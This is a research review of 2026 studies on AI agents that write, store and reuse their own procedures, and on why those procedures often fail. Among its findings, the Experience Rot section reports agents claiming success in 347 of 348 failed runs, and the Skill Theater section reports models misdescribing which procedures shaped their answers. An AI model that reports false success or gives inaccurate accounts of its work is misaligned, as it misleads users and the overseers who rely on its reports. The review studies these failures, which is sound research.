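The table gives average changes in percentage points compared with no procedure, except in the second row, which gives the range for three agents. The studies tested different models with very different starting accuracies, so the sizes of the changes are not directly comparable.

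| Study | When the model wrote the procedure | Feedback the writer had | Held-out tasks? | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, first version | Before any attempt, in the same session | None | No, written for the test task | −1.3 |
| Li and colleagues, current version | Before any attempt, in a separate session | None | No, written for the test task | −8.1 to −11.5 |
| Lei and colleagues | Before any attempt | None | Yes, with new demands | −2.6 |
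| Lei and colleagues | After the first attempt, revised after failures | Checker's results and diagnostics | Yes, with new demands | −2.6 |
| Lei and colleagues | After every attempt | Checker's results and diagnostics | Yes, with new demands | +0.4 |
| Zhong and colleagues | Before any attempt | None | Mostly, as variants of the same task | +20.3 |
| Zhong and colleagues | Before an attempt, revised after it | Its own review | Mostly, as variants of the same task | +20.9 |
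| Zhong and colleagues | Before an attempt, revised after failures | Answers from a teacher | Mostly, as variants of the same task | +17.3 |
| Huang and colleagues | After attempting half of a collection | Whether each attempt succeeded | Yes, from the same collection | +2.3 |
| Lin and colleagues, on SkillsBench | During the work, with later revisions | Its own tests and the results of running code | Probably not | +6.5 |

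## Why self-written procedures fail

An agent writes a procedure, stores it, selects it for a later task and acts on it. Mistakes can enter at any of these steps, even storage, since the agent's tools may change in the meantime. A change in average accuracy isn't enough to identify which step caused the problem. Several studies from 2026 isolate individual steps. Many of them use short lessons or records of earlier work instead of complete skill files, but these also mostly reach the model as text in its prompt.

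### Misreading a failure

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, studied agents that had only failures to learn from. For each model, they selected tasks that it had failed in all three attempts. The agent started with no stored lessons and updated its store after each new failure. It never saw a checker's verdict or a solution, so it had to work out for itself what had gone wrong. They tested three existing systems. ReasoningBank stores separate lessons, SkillOpt revises a single skill document, and Evo-Harness keeps general advice along with procedures for particular kinds of task.

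The lessons sometimes helped an agent solve a task it had just failed, but they seldom helped with held-out tasks. On a discussion website, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 11.1% of its failed tasks on a retry, but its successes on 27 held-out tasks fell from 15 to 13. A 4-billion-parameter model's successes fell from 7 to 2. Working through 800 tasks in a household simulation didn't produce lasting gains either.

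One exception was SkillOpt, which raised one model's score on a shopping test from 21.6% to 32.2%. SkillOpt adopts a new version of its procedure document only if the change improves results on a separate set of tasks, so it relies on a checker even though the agent never sees the checker's results.

Three annotators then compared the lessons with the attempts behind them. They found four kinds of error:

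- **Treating a mistake as a success.** An agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It spent its first 20 steps on drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and ran out of steps. Its lesson recommended searching every container of one type before trying another.
- **Blaming the wrong cause.** Asked for the page "Cabinets, Racks & Shelves", an agent settled for "Racks, Shelves & Drawers". Its lesson advised using the labels on a page to confirm its location, which the agent had already done.
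- **Dropping a condition.** A shopping site required the agent to click "Back" before starting a new search. The lesson became a rule to click "Back" on every results page, which would prevent it from opening a product.
- **Giving harmful instructions.** A phone-support agent wrote that it should transfer a customer to a person after three failed explanations. It later followed this rule when the customer had asked for step-by-step help and several repairs remained untried.

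The table gives the percentage of updates with each error when two models used Evo-Harness. One update could contain several errors.

| Error | Household, Qwen3.5-27B | Household, GPT-5.6 Sol | Customer service, Qwen3.5-27B | Customer service, GPT-5.6 Sol | Shopping, Qwen3.5-27B | Shopping, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake treated as success | 29.9% | 21.2% | 27.9% | 31.7% | 28.2% | 19.7% |
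| Wrong cause | 38.6% | 31.0% | 44.2% | 39.0% | 32.4% | 24.6% |
| Dropped condition or false certainty | 31.5% | 25.7% | 34.9% | 19.5% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Harmful instruction | 36.2% | 23.9% | 32.6% | 26.8% | 36.6% | 23.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol made fewer errors in 10 of the 12 comparisons, but its error rates were still high. The categories require judgement, so differences of a few points mean little.

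Better diagnosis would solve only part of the problem. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the lessons that people had verified, agents did somewhat better on the original tasks in all five combinations of model, system and test. On held-out tasks, four of the five still did no better than agents without lessons. These lessons were too closely tied to the steps and conditions of the original task.

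Learning from successful attempts helped much more than showing the agent a checker's verdicts or letting it investigate its failures further. But the successes came from tasks the model had already solved in all three attempts, and the failures came from much harder ones, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from learning from success rather than from the easier tasks.

### Learning from bad luck

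Some failures have no cause worth learning from. A tool that works 85% of the time fails in about one run in seven, even when it is the best tool available. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether models turn such failures into bad advice.

The study used 256 invented scenarios, each with two tools for a routine job. In a log of at least 180 runs of each tool, one succeeded 80–93% of the time and the other 50–70%. Nakayashiki scripted the latest run, including its outcome, so the result didn't depend on whether the agent had chosen well. A model wrote a lesson from this run, following ReasoningBank's instructions. A new session of the same model then received the log, the latest result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

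After the better tool failed by chance, models that received the lesson chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for models that saw the same log and failure but received an irrelevant note. After a lucky success, the lesson had no detectable effect, and models chose the worse tool 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note.

The 11 models varied widely around the average. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance. With their lessons, DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the worse tool in 27.7% of such cases and Qwen 3.8 Max in 39.1%.

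Not all of these choices were clear mistakes. The lessons' effect was about 18 percentage points in the half of the scenarios where a recent failure could have been a sign of a continuing fault, but only about 4 points in the half where, according to the log, failures were independent one-off events.

One of Qwen's lessons was good advice that led to a bad decision. The better of two backup tools had succeeded in 309 of 365 runs (84.7%), and the other in 196 (53.7%). After the better tool failed, the model wrote that an agent should immediately try the other one in the same run. If failures are independent and a run allows a second call, this raises the chance of a successful backup from 84.7% to 92.9%. But in the next session, the model applied the advice before anything had failed in the new run. It started with the worse tool, which lowered the first call's chance of success to 53.7%.

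Nakayashiki tried two changes to the instructions for writing lessons. Asking the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time reduced how often the agent chose the worse tool from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instruction after both successes and failures, with an option to recommend no change, reduced this to 3.1%. Both changes rely only on the model's own judgement. All the failures in the study were temporary, so it is unclear whether these instructions would make a model slower to notice a permanently broken tool.

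### Procedures that go out of date

A procedure that is correct when an agent writes it can be wrong by the time the agent uses it. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin et al., 2026) studies this with small calendar, task and mail services, each with two versions that differ in one detail. For example, a calendar field is named "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other. If the version changes and an agent keeps using the old name, the service accepts the request but stores the event without any participants.

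Six models completed a task on one version, then received a similar task after the researchers had switched to the other version without telling them. They could find the current documentation with one search. Depending on the kind of change, agents with no earlier experience succeeded 88–100% of the time, and agents with out-of-date experience succeeded 26–49% of the time. In 347 of 348 failed runs, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

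Experience had a larger effect on success, for better or worse, when the documentation was incomplete. For example, some documentation gave the range of a priority setting as 1 to 4 without indicating whether 1 or 4 was the highest priority. In these cases, the success rate was 63% without experience, 100% with valid experience and 23% with out-of-date experience.

The agents failed mainly because they stopped checking the documentation. At most 6% of experienced agents searched it before making their first change. In another set of tasks, more practice made agents less successful after a switch. Their success rate fell from 46% with one earlier task to 26% with ten.

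In most of these tests, the earlier task stayed in the conversation, but the problem persisted when agents saved their experience in notes or skills. Out-of-date notes and skills lowered success by 20 to 30 percentage points compared with valid ones, while out-of-date experience in the conversation lowered it by 53 points. Of the notes that agents saved with their skills, 92% recorded the old usage.

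Researchers often write an agent's history themselves instead of letting the agent do the earlier work. Xu and colleagues found that this can hide most of the damage.

| Source of the earlier task | Agents that checked the stored result | Success after the tool changed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own work | 30% | 46% |
| Hand-written, with a check | 84% | 88% |
| Hand-written, without a check | 17% | 58% |

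When a hand-written history included reopening the event to confirm its details, the agents copied that step along with the out-of-date request, then noticed the error and corrected it. Agents that had done the earlier task themselves checked much less often, so a test based on careful hand-written histories would make them look safer than they are. Checking doesn't explain the whole difference, because the success rate was still 12 points higher with a hand-written history that had no check than with the agents' own work, even though fewer agents checked the result.

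Giving agents a version number and a notice that the service had been updated raised success only slightly, from 46% to 50%. The next table compares two instructions that Xu and colleagues added to the new request.

| Added instruction | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 23% |
| Read the documentation first | 99% | 25% |
| Check the stored result and correct any error | 91% | 69% |

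Reading the documentation works only if it contains the answer. Success fell to 29% when the researchers put the instruction in the general instructions at the start of the conversation instead of in the new request. Checking the result more than doubled the number of model calls per task and requires a tool that can display what the service stored.

Outdated commands can similarly harm an agent that uses records of past successes. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 134 tasks in a household simulation. It solved 72.4% without past records, but only 20.1% with records of successful runs that used an older command format. Converting the old commands, which changed 19 of 877 lines, raised success to 82.1%. Cutting the unconverted records to about an eighth of their length instead raised success only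 to 23.1%, so length wasn't the main cause of the drop. The conversion uses an exact list of old commands and their replacements, so it can't repair a command that isn't on the list.

### Choosing the right lesson

An agent with many stored lessons also has to find one that fits the task. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Self-Direction that makes this choice automatically. After a failure, the model writes up to 24 short examples of what it should have done and trains an adapter on them. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that software can add or remove without changing the original model. For a new task, the software loads the adapter from the earlier task with the most similar description.

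Loading the wrong adapter made the model less accurate than using none, so a library's value depends on how often the software chooses the right one. If the right lesson adds 12 percentage points to the chance of success and a wrong one subtracts 6, the software must choose correctly more than a third of the time for the library to help. A larger library can cover more tasks, but it also contains more lessons irrelevant to each task. Choosing lessons by comparing task descriptions can fail, because tasks with almost identical descriptions can require different rules.

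Kansal and colleagues tested Self-Direction with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches and other tools. Accuracy rose from 38.8% to 55.8%, but part of that gain came from retrying questions the agent got wrong. Allowing three attempts per question without any lessons raised accuracy by 10.9 points, so the lessons contributed about 6 of the 17 points. Accuracy was 10.3 points higher when the lessons were stored in adapters than when the model's reflections were put in its prompt.

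The better evidence of lasting learning comes from tests on new tasks. Lessons from easier GAIA questions raised accuracy on harder, unseen ones by 10.5 points. On a test of office work, three adapters from one group of tasks raised accuracy on another group from 75.0% to 87.5%. Both results are encouraging, but the second involved choosing among only three adapters, which is much easier than choosing among hundreds.

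Self-Direction relies on outside confirmation that the agent has failed. In GAIA, a program compares the agent's answer with a stored correct answer. In ordinary use, a user or an automated test would have to report the mistake. The agent's own report would be a poor substitute, since the agents Xu and colleagues studied described nearly all their failures as successes.

### Following a lesson where it doesn't apply

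In *Skill Use or Skill Theater?*, Hu, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on a procedure's content or its name. They gave models logic and mathematics problems with a correct procedure, the same procedure under a different name, or different content under the original name. They compared each answer with the same model's answer without a procedure, then asked the model whether it had used one.

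The answers followed a procedure's content more reliably than its name. The models' accounts of what had influenced them were unreliable. They sometimes failed to acknowledge procedures that had changed their answers, and cited others that had made no difference. Teams of models also named procedures that nobody had supplied. Someone who wants to remove harmful procedures from a library therefore can't rely on the agent to identify them, and has to compare the agent's results with and without each one.

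A procedure can also do harm even when its content is correct. In Zhang and Lin's *After the Fix* (2026), an agent failed a task, then used feedback to repair its work until a checker accepted it. The researchers gave experience from before or after the repair to an agent working on a related task. One version of this experience consisted of abstract procedures, much like a skill file. The table shows successes out of 100 related tasks.

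| Procedures from the first task | Insurance and consulting | Banking, law and consulting, with the first task's files | Banking, law and consulting, without those files |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 44 | 47 |
| From before the repair | 35 | 39 | 44 |
| From after the repair | 64 | 42 | 45 |

In the insurance and consulting tasks, many of the lessons were about steps that were still needed when the customer changed. An agent had to open a ticket before acting and close it afterwards, whatever it decided. Procedures from before the repair led to 40 violations of such rules, compared with 7 for those from after it. The statistical evidence for the overall gain is weaker when the analysis groups similar tasks, and the gain depends on a checker and up to ten rounds of feedback on the first task.

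The procedures gave no clear benefit in the other two sets of tasks. One pair of company valuations shows how an accepted repair can make the next answer wrong. Valuations discount future money because a later payment is worth less than the same payment today. In the first task, the user approved discounting the company's final value over full years. The second user explicitly asked for mid-year discounting, which meant using 5.5 years instead of 6.

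At an illustrative discount rate of 10%, the two conventions give different present values for $100:

- Over 6 years, 100 ÷ 1.1^6 = $56.45.
- Over 5.5 years, 100 ÷ 1.1^5.5 = $59.20.

With the procedures from the repaired task, the agent calculated both versions but chose the six-year one. Its two final figures were 40.45 and 44.83 instead of 41.62 and 46.22, about 3% too low. The agent passed this task with no experience from the first one and with experience from before the repair, but it scored zero with every version of the experience from after the repair.

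The agent could do the calculation, and the lesson had been right for the first user. A safer lesson would have recorded that full-year discounting was that user's choice and included an instruction to follow the convention in each new request.
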